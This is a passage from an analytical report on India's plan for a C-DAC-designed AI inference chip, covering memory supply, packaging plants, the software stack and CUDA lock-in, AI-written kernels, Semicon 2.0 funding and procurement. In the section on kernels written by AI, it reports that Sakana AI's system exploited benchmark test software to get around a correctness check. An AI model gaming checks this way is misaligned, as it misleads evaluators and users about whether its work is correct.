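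If each chip used four 24 GB memory stacks, India's 50,000 chips would need 200,000 stacks. That is fewer than the 220,000 in a single Japanese system that Nvidia is building with Noetra, which will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs with eight stacks each. But Nvidia buys for hundreds of such customers and can sign contracts that help pay for new factories. C-DAC would approach the same three suppliers with one order and no record of selling AI chips.

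The shortage matters much less for samples in 2028, because a few hundred stacks would be enough. It would become a serious problem in 2029, when C-DAC wants a chip ready for production. The 2026 contracts were settled before the year began, which suggests C-DAC would need to agree on its 2029 supply during 2028, perhaps before it knew whether the chip worked.

C-DAC could avoid HBM by keeping the model in on-chip memory spread across many chips, as Groq does, or by using the graphics memory in gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 reads its 32 GB of graphics memory at 1.8 TB a second, a little over half the H100's memory speed. A 70 GB model would need to be split across three of these cards. Graphics memory comes from the same three companies as HBM but doesn't need HBM's special packaging.

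### Packaging and testing

The foundry's wafers go through a first test before they are cut into chips. Fine needles touch the contacts on each chip, and a machine records which chips work and which of their cores are faulty. This test matters more for chips that use HBM, because attaching expensive memory stacks to a processor that doesn't work wastes them. After packaging, engineers test the chip again at full load, which takes equipment that can remove hundreds of watts of heat.

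Wire bonding, the simplest kind of packaging, connects the edges of the chip to its package with thin wires. In flip-chip packaging, the chip lies face down on small metal bumps spread over its whole surface, which allows many more connections. HBM needs even more connections, because each stack has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the latest generation. An ordinary package can't fit that many wires between the memory and the processor, so manufacturers usually place both on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with much finer wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate.

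CoWoS has been scarce since the AI boom began in 2023, although TSMC has expanded it quickly. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that customers would want about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026, with Nvidia taking roughly 60%. If each Indian chip needed a 1,600 mm² interposer, 27 would fit on a wafer, so 50,000 chips would take about 1,900 wafers. That is about 0.2% of the forecast, but C-DAC would again have to wait behind much larger buyers. Samsung, Intel and the packaging companies ASE and Amkor offer alternatives.

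No packaging plant in India seems able to join HBM to a processor today. The India Semiconductor Mission approved 12 projects in its first phase, worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $17 billion). Nine are packaging plants, and five of those were in commercial production by 17 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

| Project | What it does | Commercial production |
|---|---|---|
| Tata and PSMC, Gujarat | Silicon fab, 28–110 nm | Mid-2028, with 28 nm by 2029 |
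| SiCSem, Odisha | Fab for silicon-carbide power chips | 2027–28 |
| Crystal Matrix, Gujarat | Fab for gallium-nitride displays | About 2029 |
| Micron, Gujarat | Packages ordinary memory and storage chips | Since February 2026 |
| Kaynes, Gujarat | Wire bonding, flip chip, photonics | Since March 2026 |
| CG Semi, Gujarat | Wire bonding, flip chip | Since July 2026 |
| CDIL, Punjab | Packages power devices | Since September 2026 |
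| Suchi Semicon, Gujarat | Packages simple single-function devices | Since September 2026 |
| Tata, Assam | Wire bonding, flip chip, several chips in one package | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| HCL and Foxconn, Uttar Pradesh | Packages display drivers | 2027 |
| ASIP, Andhra Pradesh | Wire bonding, flip chip | No date known |
| 3D Glass Solutions, Odisha | Glass interposers, stacked-chip modules | August 2028 |

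Micron's plant handles ordinary memory. Although Micron also makes HBM, it chose Singapore for its new HBM packaging plant. Tata's plant in Assam will be by far the largest. It is now doing pilot runs and will eventually handle up to 48 million chips a day, according to Indian Defense News' *48 Million Chips A Day* (2026). Its "system-in-package" technology combines several chips in one package, and Tata has announced that it will make car modules for Qualcomm there. Neither this work nor the official list of the plant's packages suggests that it will handle interposers for HBM.

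The plant that 3D Glass Solutions is building in Odisha comes closest. It will make interposers from glass, which can also carry very fine wiring, and the official list of its uses includes AI computing. But the American company has not announced that it will attach HBM there, and full-volume production is not due until August 2030. At its planned capacity of 13,200 stacked-chip modules a year, the plant would need nearly four years to supply 50,000 Indian AI chips if each used one module.

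If C-DAC chose a design without HBM, India could do much more of the work. A chip like Groq's, or one with graphics memory, can use a flip-chip package, and Tata, Kaynes and CG Semi all list that technology. A very large, hot processor would be harder to package than the car and phone chips these companies expect to handle, but TSMC could plausibly ship finished wafers to Assam by 2028 for packaging and final testing.

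For a chip with HBM, India would need another plant or a major extension of an existing one. ANI's *Indias electronics manufacturing push moves upstream* reports that the ministry opened applications for Semicon 2.0 on 6 November 2026, with advanced packaging as a priority. Micron's plant took about two years and eight months from Cabinet approval to commercial production. At that pace, a plant approved in early 2027 would start commercial production in late 2029, too late for Krishnan's two-year deadline but possibly in time for the first large batches of C-DAC's chip.

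## The software the chip would need

A new chip cannot run a language model until engineers have written several layers of software for it. Most model developers write Python using PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, and other programs turn that code into commands for the chip.

### From a line of Python to the chip

When a PyTorch program multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then replaces negative results with zero, a common step in neural networks, PyTorch checks which device holds the data and looks up that device's code for each operation. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operations, although software can break them down into about 250 basic ones.

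If the chip ran the two operations separately, it would write the product to memory and then read it back to remove the negative numbers. PyTorch's torch.compile feature avoids this. It extracts a graph of the model's operations and fuses those that can run together, according to *PyGraph* (2025). One kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, can then do both steps before writing anything back to memory.

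For GPUs, torch.compile usually writes kernels in Triton, an open-source language for describing how to calculate one tile of the result. Triton's compiler translates the kernel in stages, and the last ones use LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler parts, to produce instructions for the particular chip. For large matrix multiplications, PyTorch often calls a kernel from the chip manufacturer's hand-tuned library instead.

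A runtime library on the server's CPU then reserves memory on the GPU, copies the numbers there and puts the kernel in a queue. The library reaches the GPU through the driver, the part of the operating system that controls the device. On the chip, firmware (software for the built-in control processors) helps start the work and adjusts the clock speed and power.

A new chip needs something at every level, but its makers can take a good deal from open projects.

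| Level | What the makers can reuse | What they must write |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, which has a slot for new devices | Code that connects the slot to the chip |
| Model compiler | torch.compile, or OpenXLA, a similar project that began at Google | A plug-in with rules for what runs well on the chip |
| Kernel compiler | Triton and LLVM | Support for the chip's matrix units and on-chip memory |
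| Kernels and libraries | Open kernels as a starting point | Fast matrix multiplication and attention |
| Runtime | Open standards such as OpenCL | Memory copies, kernel launches, links between chips |
| Driver | Linux's common code for accelerators | Most of the code that controls the chip |
| Firmware | A small open-source operating system | Nearly everything else |

C-DAC's choice of RISC-V helps with the kernel compiler, because LLVM can already produce ordinary RISC-V instructions. But a matrix unit needs its own instructions, which C-DAC would have to add to LLVM and then to Triton. Red Hat's *Democratizing AI Accelerators and GPU Kernel Programming using Triton* (2024) describes Triton's goal as kernels that work on several vendors' chips and run almost as fast as hand-tuned code. A kernel with tile sizes that suit an Nvidia chip may still run slowly on another chip until somebody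 retunes it.

Another route is SYCL, an open standard for C++ programs that run on different kinds of chip. Codeplay's *Introducing the oneAPI Construction Kit* (2023) describes a kit for adapting an existing SYCL compiler to new accelerators, using a RISC-V design as its example. According to slides by Sommer (2023), the chip's makers need to supply only a runtime component and a compiler that turns a standard intermediate code into the chip's instructions. Programs would then run on the chip, but not necessarily fast.

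### Why customers stay with CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for everything between the framework and the chip. Nvidia introduced it in 2006 as a small extension of the C programming language, and it did not earn a profit for ten years, according to Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20*. It now has more than 1,000 libraries, for jobs from image processing to predicting the structure of proteins. Most of it is closed. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) lists the compiler, the driver library and the mathematics libraries as proprietary.

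A lab that writes only ordinary PyTorch can change chips fairly easily. Switching is harder for a lab that has written its own kernels, uses CUDA libraries with no equivalent elsewhere, or has spent months tuning its code for one type of GPU. After switching, engineers must also check that the model still gives the same answers. Staying with Nvidia takes very little work by comparison. Ian Buck, the Nvidia executive who led CUDA's development, told Computer Weekly that code written for CUDA 1.0 still runs on Vera Rubin.

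A rival can recompile a customer's CUDA source code, but Nvidia's licence forbids translating the output of its tools for use on other companies' chips. AMD provides a tool that converts CUDA source into its own, very similar language. *Supporting CUDA for an extended RISC-V GPU architecture* (Han, Tine and colleagues, 2021) describes a research tool that converts CUDA source into a standard intermediate code and then into RISC-V instructions. This tool would not replace the closed libraries that many CUDA programs call.

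### What C-DAC and Agrani have

The late November account of C-DAC's plans named two software tools, Chakra and Paras, and only Paras has a reliable public description. *Open Source Initiatives*, a web page of the National Supercomputing Mission, describes a C-DAC compiler called ParaS that supports the 2020 version of SYCL. The page does not mention an AI chip, so only the name connects this compiler with the reported tool. The connection is plausible, since the chip would need software of this kind.

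If they are the same, Paras would do roughly the job of CUDA's compiler. *A Survey of Recent Developments in SYCL Compiler Implementations* (2026) reports that SYCL is increasingly common in scientific computing and can also run neural networks on different accelerators. Intel already uses it for many of the kernels that let PyTorch run on Intel GPUs. *SYCLARA* (Rostami Bilandi, Donchev Kabadzhov and Appuswamy, 2025) describes an open platform for testing SYCL programs on RISC-V accelerators. ParaS appears to have few outside users, since C-DAC's page on the code-sharing site GitHub shows only eight stars for it.

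No reliable account of Chakra seems to exist. NSM's *HPC Software Stack*, an official list of the software on C-DAC's supercomputers, doesn't include it, though it does include a similarly named monitoring tool, C-Chakshu. Chakra is also the name of an international open format for recording what an AI program does, which engineers use to simulate new hardware. C-DAC may have adopted that format or given the name to something new.

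The same official list shows that C-DAC's supercomputers currently rely on Nvidia's CUDA drivers and on compilers from Intel and the open-source GNU project. C-DAC has its own tool, CAPC, which converts sequential programs into parallel ones for GPUs. It has also moved a seismic program from CUDA to SYCL, and Intel reports that the new version ran 1.75 times as fast on an Intel GPU as on Nvidia's A100. The comparison favours Intel's chip, which is newer, but the work is relevant practice for C-DAC's programmers.

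Agrani Labs plans to write libraries and "AI frameworks" for its GPU, in addition to a compiler and system software, according to Outlook Business' *Agrani Labs Launches from Stealth, Raises $8M Seed*. "AI frameworks" more likely means connections to existing frameworks than a rival to PyTorch, which would be a poor use of a hundred people. The company reports early versions of the hardware and software together, which presumably run on a simulator or FPGAs. It has not published how fast any model runs on the GPU.

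### Vortex as a starting point

Georgia Tech's Vortex GPU comes with much of the software that a new design lacks. It includes a simulator, a runtime library, OpenCL support and an LLVM-based compiler as well as the hardware code, according to *Decoupled Control Flow and Data Access in RISC-V GPGPUs* (2025). Designers can choose the number of cores, warps and threads. One core corresponds roughly to a quarter of an Nvidia streaming multiprocessor.

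*Vortex* (Tine, Elsabbagh and colleagues, 2021) extends RISC-V as little as possible so that existing compilers need few changes. The few new instructions start warps, synchronise them and handle threads that take different branches of a program. The largest version had 32 cores on an Intel FPGA and a peak of 25.6 billion operations a second at 200 MHz.

This version's 32 cores can perform 128 operations per clock cycle, or four per core. A language model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 billion operations per token, so this version could produce at most about four tokens a second, and real programs rarely reach the peak. On a dedicated chip running at 1.5 GHz, the same cores would perform 192 billion operations a second, but the H100's ordinary cores would still be about 350 times as fast.

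A team could add more cores, but each extra core competes for memory. The 2021 design also lacks matrix units, fast links to other chips and a tuned library for language models, and OpenCL support alone is not enough to run PyTorch. Ventus, a RISC-V GPU from Tsinghua University in China, needed a similar set of basic tools. Its code repository includes a version of LLVM, an OpenCL library, a simulator, a driver and test programs. India could save perhaps a year by copying these tools from either project, but most of the work on speed would remain.

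### How long challengers have needed

AMD's experience is the usual evidence that challengers need years to develop their software. AMD released ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, in 2016. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis timed 16-bit matrix multiplications on AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's H100. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second, or 47% of its advertised peak, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73%. The MI300X was thus 14% slower in the test, although its advertised peak was a third higher. Software explains only part of the shortfall, because chips also lower their clock speed under heavy load.

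The gap had narrowed by late 2025 but not closed. A small team at Stanford wrote a set of kernels for AMD GPUs, called HipKittens, that in some tests ran 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as the best available alternatives. For those operations, AMD's customers had been getting less speed than their chips could deliver.

Huawei has done better on a narrow task. In June 2025 it published measurements of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 running on its Ascend 910C chips. The attention kernel reached 65% of the chip's peak, compared with 67% for DeepSeek's own kernel on Nvidia's H800. These are Huawei's figures for one carefully tuned operation, published about seven years after it announced the first Ascend chips.

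Adopting chips from a supplier other than Nvidia takes work from the customer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses AMD GPUs and its own accelerators alongside Nvidia's to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. But Meta had a long history of work specific to Nvidia, and it had to adapt hardware and software together to train models well on AMD's chips. The paper has 58 authors, nearly twice the number of people on C-DAC's original chip team.

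The claim holds for a chip that has to run everyone's programs, especially for training, but it is much weaker for a chip that only runs inference on a few chosen models. OpenAI needed only about three months with its Jalapeño samples, partly because it also controlled the models.

### Kernels written by AI

Others argue that AI systems can now write the missing kernels. The usual test is KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in early 2025. It has 250 tasks in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete models. The AI system receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. The benchmark compares the two programs' outputs on random inputs and then times both. At first, the best AI systems matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks when given one attempt at each.

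KernelAgent, a system from the PyTorch team, now produces correct kernels for all 250 tasks, according to PyTorch's *KernelAgent*. On the 100 single operations, its kernels ran on average 1.56 times as fast as those from torch.compile's default setting. Several agents divide the work, and PyTorch reports that they check every kernel by compiling it, running it on a GPU and comparing it with a PyTorch reference.

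KernelBench has known flaws. One task finds the largest number in each row and then subtracts the average of what remains, which is that same number, so the answer is always zero and a program can pass without doing the matrix multiplication. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, then withdrew some of the results when users found that its system had exploited the test software to get around the correctness check. The benchmark also uses fixed input sizes, whereas a chatbot has to handle conversations of different lengths.

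For India, a result on an unfamiliar chip is more relevant, because models are trained on vast amounts of public CUDA code and almost none for a chip that does not exist yet. In December 2025, Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system had written correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own accelerators, and had cut development time from weeks to hours. Few outsiders have written code for Meta's accelerators, so the system must have relied heavily on documentation and test results.

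An AI agent that writes kernels still needs a working compiler, a good manual and something to run them on. Until sample chips arrive, it would have to use a simulator or FPGAs. A one-millisecond kernel at 1.5 GHz takes 1.5 million clock cycles, so a simulator that runs 10,000 cycles a second would need two and a half minutes for each attempt. AI can also help with the lower-level software. It wrote the firmware and drivers for Redwood, an FPGA prototype.

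C-DAC might not want to send its chip's manual to a foreign AI service. *Correct First, Fast Second* (Tsou and Wu, 2026) studies how well a 7-billion-parameter model on a local machine can write CUDA kernels, but C-DAC could run far larger open-weight models on India's existing GPUs.

AI has therefore made writing kernels a much smaller obstacle than it was for AMD. The startup Luminal raised $23 million from investors to compete with CUDA (Wheatley, 2026, *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup*). But Nvidia's customers use the same agents, and Buck argues that these agents are speeding up the adoption of CUDA. Kernels that are easier to write would help an Indian chip run a given model, but Nvidia could keep its lead in tools, reliability and the range of programs that work on the first day.

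### The smallest useful set

Running one model takes far less software than supporting all of PyTorch. Param-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model from BharatGen, would be a suitable first choice. A model of this type needs only about ten kinds of operation, chiefly matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and a few simple calculations on each number. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote a complete program to run Meta's Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of C.

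C-DAC would need firmware, a driver, a small runtime, a compiler for the chip's instructions, and those ten or so kernels. Matrix multiplication and attention would take up nearly all the running time, so engineers could tune those two by hand and leave the rest fairly simple.

Above the kernels, an inference engine loads the model, manages the KV cache and groups users' requests. The open-source llama.cpp can run an operation on the CPU if the accelerator has no kernel for it, so the team could add kernels one at a time. Turiyam AI's engine, which has already run on C-DAC's servers, is an Indian alternative. The origin of the accelerator hardware is uncertain, so the demonstration does not support the claim that Turiyam's chief executive, Sanchayan Sinha, made to CIO Insider, that it proved India could build everything from the model to the computing platform.

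Two more programs can run on ordinary computers. One converts the model's parameters to the chip's number format, and the other compares the model's output on the chip with its output on an existing GPU. The comparison should include every Indian language the model supports, because rounding tends to harm the output more in languages with less training data.

How fast the software has to be depends on its use. With the same memory speed and number format as in the earlier 28 nm example, Param-1 could produce at most 34 tokens a second for one user. Kernels that used 80% of the memory's speed would give about 28, and poor ones that used 30% would give 10, which is still fast enough to read comfortably. A data centre running the poor kernels would need 2.7 times as many chips for the same output, which would make it much more expensive.

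A mixture-of-experts or speech model would need extra kernels, and training would need a backward version of almost every operation. But C-DAC can write the kernels that Param-1 needs and test them on FPGAs while the foundry makes the chip, if its architects have stopped changing the instruction set. Only the final tuning has to wait for sample chips.

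## Who would pay for the chip, and who would buy it

Officials and newspapers have linked an Indian GPU to three public budgets. Krishnan put it under Semicon 2.0. In May 2025, Business Standard's *India-made GPUs to be tech demo-ready by 2025, production by 2029* placed it under the IndiaAI Mission. Indian Defense News' *C‑DAC’s Indigenous AI Inference Chip Enters Trial Run* (2026) reports that the National Supercomputing Mission funds C-DAC's chip. MeitY's statement of March 2026 agrees, so C-DAC probably has a budget outside Semicon 2.0. The Indian Defense News article also reports that HCL Infosystems won a government tender to test the chip.

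### What Semicon 2.0 offers a chip designer

The Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0 on 15 July 2026, and MeitY published the detailed rules on 31 August. The programme covers chip design, machines and materials, fabs, packaging, research, and training. The Cabinet's release, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, does not divide the ₹1,27,500 crore among these six areas. Factories will probably get most of the money. The government will pay 40% of the cost of a large silicon fab, which must cost at least ₹20,000 crore, so each would receive at least ₹8,000 crore.

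None of the published rules seems to name a GPU. The official summary of the design pillar, India Semiconductor Mission's *SEMICON 2.0*, lists "Compute" among the building blocks India wants, with memory, power, networking, sensors and radio. Vaishnaw's definition of compute ranges from microcontrollers to high-performance computing, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*. The government has prioritised about 100 chips across the six categories, Financial Express' *Semicon 2.0 notified to widen push beyond fabs* reports, and a GPU could easily be one of them. A call for bids would show whether it is, but the programme's application page, India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0*, invites proposals only for machines and materials, fabs, and packaging.

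Design companies can apply for strategic projects, for commercial projects, or for an incentive on their sales. For strategic projects, C-DAC will invite bids and give the winners money and design tools, according to The Indian Express' *Semicon 2.0*. C-DAC and the company will own the design jointly, but C-DAC may sell it only if the company breaks its contract.

If Krishnan's GPU takes this route, C-DAC will choose the designer of a chip that may compete with its own. In *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, Kotasthane (2026) sees a conflict of interest in C-DAC both running the bidding and owning part of the result. He also argues that venture capitalists won't fund a company that shares its design with the state, which would leave strategic projects to defence contractors and subsidised consortia. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research objects on similar grounds in Das Gupta's *Time to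 plug chip design gap*, and points out that the American CHIPS Act makes no claim on companies' designs. The objection matters a lot for a startup such as Agrani Labs, but much less for L&T Semiconductor, which has a large parent group, or for any project the government fully funds.

For commercial projects, a small company can get half of its costs in advance, up to ₹15 crore, or about $1.6 million at ₹95 to the dollar. Beyond that, the government can buy shares on terms similar to private investors'. Larger companies can choose royalty financing instead. A company that took ₹100 crore this way would pay the government 5% of the product's net revenue until it had paid ₹150 crore, which would take ₹3,000 crore of net revenue.

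These sums are small for an AI chip. Agrani has raised $8 million of the roughly $200 million that its chief executive thinks a chip can cost, and the maximum advance would lift its total to $9.6 million. If the government then matched private investors dollar for dollar (the official summary gives no ratio), Agrani would still have to raise about $95 million more privately. India's chip design startups together have attracted only $161 million in venture capital since 2023, according to Das Gupta.

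The sales incentive would help even less. The government will reimburse 9% of net sales for five years, up to ₹30 crore per application. A chip priced at $10,000 would reach that limit after about 3,500 units, and on sales of 50,000 units the incentive would equal only 0.6% of revenue.

Approval could also take time. MeitY's secretary, currently Krishnan, can approve up to ₹100 crore (about $10 million) for a design project, the minister up to ₹500 crore, and the Cabinet anything larger, Kotasthane writes. A GPU project with a budget like that of C-DAC's chip would have to go through a tender and then the Cabinet, but a project starting from scratch needs its team and architecture ready by about June 2027.

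The scheme suits IIT Delhi's micro-GPU much better, because academic institutions can use the government's design tools and shuttle runs, and a 65 nm display chip needs little more.

### What the first design scheme achieved

The government has supported chip designers since 2021 through the Design Linked Incentive. Under its original rules, a company could claim back up to half of its eligible design costs, capped at ₹15 crore. It could also receive 4–6% of its net sales, up to ₹30 crore. The scheme paid companies back after they had spent the money, so a startup first had to find the funds elsewhere. Semicon 2.0 pays in advance as the company reaches agreed milestones.

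The government wanted to fund 100 startups and had approved 24 projects by July 2026. It had also given 105 companies access to EDA tools, which many startups cannot afford to license. The Hitavada's *Rs 1.64 lakh cr India approved 12 chip manufacturing projects* quotes an official count of 23 tape-outs. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet briefing* (2026), 15 of the 24 funded startups have received venture capital. That may be the scheme's best result, although some of the startups might have attracted investors anyway.

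MeitY spent only about ₹121 crore on the scheme from April 2023 to December 2025, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary report on the ministry's budget. The original budgets for those three financial years were ₹200 crore each. If all ₹121 crore had gone to the 24 projects, each would have received an average of about ₹5 crore, or $500,000. The critics Das Gupta cites say even a basic chip can cost over $10 million to design. The scheme has helped companies make chips for smart meters, cameras and broadband equipment, but it has not yet financed anything as expensive as a data-centre GPU.

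### C-DAC's $200 million

Officials told Mint that C-DAC's chip has a target budget of $200 million, or about ₹1,900 crore, for the five financial years from April 2025 to March 2030. The newspaper also reported allocations to C-DAC of ₹275 crore and ₹280 crore for the first two years. These figures match C-DAC's entire annual grant in the parliamentary report, so they don't appear to be budgets for the chip alone.

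That grant was already ₹270 crore in each of the two preceding years, and an extra ₹5 crore a year cannot pay for a 2 nm chip. The grant supports 12 centres, which work on quantum computing, health technology, cyber security and car electronics as well as processors, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Notes on Demands for Grants, 2025-2026*.

Most of the money must therefore come from elsewhere. MeitY funds its share of the National Supercomputing Mission from a broad research budget of ₹1,248 crore for 2026–27. The chip needs an average of ₹380 crore a year, which would be 30% of that budget if nobody else contributed. The budget also funds other research, including work on 5G, blockchain and language technology. MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore. It told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the smaller amount would last for the first two or three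 quarters and that it would request more if necessary.

Spending on a chip is uneven, with large bills for masks, wafers and licensed design blocks around tape-out. If the ministry has to wait for a supplementary budget then, C-DAC could lose its place at the foundry. A firm commitment for the year of the tape-out is therefore much more useful than a target of $200 million over five years.

### What a leading-edge chip costs to design

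The most widely quoted estimates, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), rise from roughly $50 million for a 28 nm chip to $250 million at 7 nm, $450 million at 5 nm and $725 million at 2 nm. By these estimates, C-DAC has a little over a quarter of what it needs.

The IBS figures are rough, however. In an earlier series, IBS put the cost of a 5 nm chip at more than $540 million. The estimates assume a complex design and include a lot of software, whereas an AI chip repeats the same core many times and C-DAC only has to support a few models at first. Engineers in India also cost less than those in California. Startups have built chips for less than IBS estimated. IBS had put a 16 nm design at more than $100 million, but Groq had raised only about $67 million in total before its large funding round of April 2021, and its first chip, made at 14 nm, was already running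 by then.

At assumed prices, a $200 million budget for a 2 nm chip might be divided as follows. Two hundred engineers at $50,000 a year would cost $40 million over four years. Two tape-outs, at $40 million each for masks and sample wafers, would cost another $80 million. The remaining $80 million would have to cover EDA tools, licensed blocks, outside design services, packaging, test boards and extra software staff. This budget is tight but not absurd, though a third tape-out would take half of that remainder.

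The budget could therefore cover one inference chip. It would leave a reasonable reserve for mistakes at 5 nm or 7 nm, but at 2 nm C-DAC would have to keep the design simple and have a working chip by the second tape-out. Leaving out HBM would also save money on licences and packaging.

C-DAC's budget of $200 million is too small to develop a training GPU that competes with Nvidia's. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development across all its products in the financial year to January 2025, or more than $200 million every six days. A closer comparison is the Blackwell generation alone, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said cost about $10 billion to develop, 50 times C-DAC's budget.

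None of this includes volume production, which somebody would have to order. If each finished chip cost $5,000 to make, including its memory and package, 50,000 of them would cost $250 million, more than the whole development budget.

### Who uses India's GPUs now

The IndiaAI Mission mostly subsidises the use of GPUs rather than buying them. Private companies such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta buy the chips and rent them out by the hour, and the government pays part of the bill for approved startups, researchers and students. Business Standard reported that first-round bids averaged about ₹116 an hour for low-end chips and ₹150 for high-end ones, compared with an international price of $2.50 to $3. A planned 40% discount would reduce the Indian rates to about ₹70 and ₹90. *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission* (Shivalkar, 2026) gives ₹65 as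 the lowest price.

The official count in June 2026 was more than 45,000 GPUs. The press has also reported 62,000, a figure reached by adding 24,000 new GPUs to an earlier 38,000. The 62,000 may include GPUs that companies have offered or ordered but not yet installed. In February 2026, Vaishnaw set a goal of at least 200,000 GPUs, without a detailed timeline.

It is hard to tell how busy the pool is. By August 2026, 237 projects had received subsidised computing that covered 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, according to the Press Information Bureau. That is 9.318 million hours, or:

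9,318,000 / 45,000 ≈ 207 hours per GPU

This is less than nine days of use per GPU, which would suggest that the pool has been idle almost all the time and that India hardly needs more chips.

But the hours probably don't measure the whole pool's use, because they cover only subsidised projects, while the companies can also rent GPUs to ordinary customers. The pool was also much smaller in 2025, so an average over today's 45,000 GPUs is too low. The figure also doesn't fit the mission's other numbers. In late 2025 its computing portal listed 21,986 of 38,183 GPUs as assigned to users. If those had run continuously, they would have reached 93.18 lakh hours in under 18 days.

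The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. Reports from that time put the subsidies already paid at ₹761 crore. Even if the government had covered the full ₹150 an hour, that sum would have paid for about 51 million GPU-hours, more than five times the official figure for August 2026. The ₹761 crore must include money promised but not yet paid, since the parliamentary report shows that the entire mission had spent only ₹276 crore by the end of December 2025. The August figure may also leave out some large model developers, or count only hours already used. Until the mission publishes hours used and hours available for the same period, these numbers can't show whether the GPUs are idle or overbooked.

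For an Indian chip, the kind of work matters more than the total number of hours. The Press Information Bureau says the pool is for developing, training and testing models, while C-DAC's chip is for inference. Its natural customers are public bodies that run finished models for citizens, and there are still few such bodies. The IndiaAI initiatives had put 20 AI solutions into use in public institutions by August 2026. That number could grow a lot by 2029, when C-DAC expects to have a chip ready for production, but anyone ordering tens of thousands of chips would be counting on that growth.

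### What a guaranteed order would do

With a guaranteed order, the government would promise in advance to buy a certain number of chips at a fixed price, provided they passed a test by a certain date. The designer could show this contract to investors and to the foundry, both of which would otherwise have to guess whether anyone would buy the chip. The order would also spread the cost of the design over more units:

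cost per chip = design cost / number of chips + manufacturing cost

The table assumes $5,000 for manufacturing and compares C-DAC's budget with the IBS estimate for a 2 nm design.

| Chips ordered | If the design costs $200 million | If the design costs $725 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $25,000 | $77,500 |
| 50,000 | $9,000 | $19,500 |
| 100,000 | $7,000 | $12,250 |

In an order of 10,000, each Indian chip would cost about as much as an H100 did when it was new. The order would come to $250 million, or nearly ₹2,400 crore, more than twice the IndiaAI Mission's ₹1,000 crore budget for 2026–27. An order for 100,000 chips would cost about ₹6,650 crore, almost two-thirds of what the government approved for the mission's five years.

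C-DAC said early on that its chip would cost up to 50% less than Nvidia's. At half the price of a $25,000 GPU, the chip would sell for $12,500. Manufacturing would take $5,000 of that, leaving $7,500 per chip for the design, so by the same formula C-DAC would have to sell about 27,000 chips to recover $200 million. But prices for older GPUs fall. If a comparable GPU cost only $15,000 by 2029, a chip at half that price would leave $2,500 for the design, and C-DAC would have to sell 80,000.

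The government could also treat the design cost as research spending and charge buyers only for manufacturing. The chip would then look cheap at $5,000, even if few were made. Taxpayers would still have paid the $200 million, but that might be reasonable for a chip that, Mint reports, may never go on general sale.

The size of India's GPU pool makes an order for 27,000 chips conceivable. The order would be about 17% of the 155,000 GPUs needed to expand the pool from 45,000 to 200,000. Many of the GPUs that companies bought in 2025 will also need replacing around 2030, when C-DAC plans to deploy its chip. The mission's tenders already accept AI hardware other than GPUs, so an inference chip could qualify. But the government would have to buy the chips itself or persuade private cloud companies to buy them. So far, the mission's plans for its own hardware include a government facility with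 only 3,000 GPUs.

Kotasthane argues that Indian manufacturers prefer foreign suppliers with a record of reliability, so a sales subsidy may win few customers unless somebody in India commits to buying the chip. A customer who switches also has to pay for new tests and accept a greater chance of failure.

### The risk of a slower chip

A purchase guarantee moves much of that risk from the designer to the users. If the Indian chip ran at half the speed of an H100, a researcher who now pays ₹90 an hour would need a rate of ₹45 for the same work to cost the same, and a ten-day job would take twenty days. The researcher might also spend weeks adapting software, and no hourly discount would make up for that time.

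The loss can cancel out a low purchase price. Suppose the Indian chip cost $7,000 and did a third of the work of a $15,000 foreign one. To match it, the government would need three Indian chips, for $21,000, plus more servers and probably more electricity. Poorly tuned kernels alone could cause a performance gap nearly this large.

China has already run into this problem. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that the company returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. It still tried to use Huawei's for inference. India could avoid the worst of these problems by leaving training on foreign GPUs and using its own chip first for government services, where a citizen asking about a pension will not notice which chip produces the answer. India could also let researchers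 choose its chip at a lower hourly price, and their choices would show roughly how much it was worth to them.

The government could also order in stages, buying perhaps 1,000 chips first and the rest only after those had run a real service for several months. This would give the designer less certainty and make the first chips expensive, but it would limit the loss if the design disappointed, and officials may insist on it. Kotasthane expects them to be overcautious about investing in startups because India's public auditors and investigators tend to treat lost money as possible impropriety. Officials would have the same fear about buying chips that turned out to be slow. The test in the contract should therefore measure the cost of producing a given amount of output on a named model, and compare it with the cost on other chips on sale at delivery. If officials instead fixed the target in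 2027 and the chips arrived in 2029, a chip could pass the test and still be a poor purchase.

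## How much foreign dependence an Indian GPU would remove

An Indian-designed GPU would protect India if Nvidia stopped selling to it, but it would not free India from US export controls. Every foundry India is likely to use depends on American technology, so the US government could block the chip's manufacture much as it could block a sale by Nvidia. Even so, officials' long-term goal is to have something to fall back on if India ever faces sanctions, Mint reports.

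### The refusals officials remember

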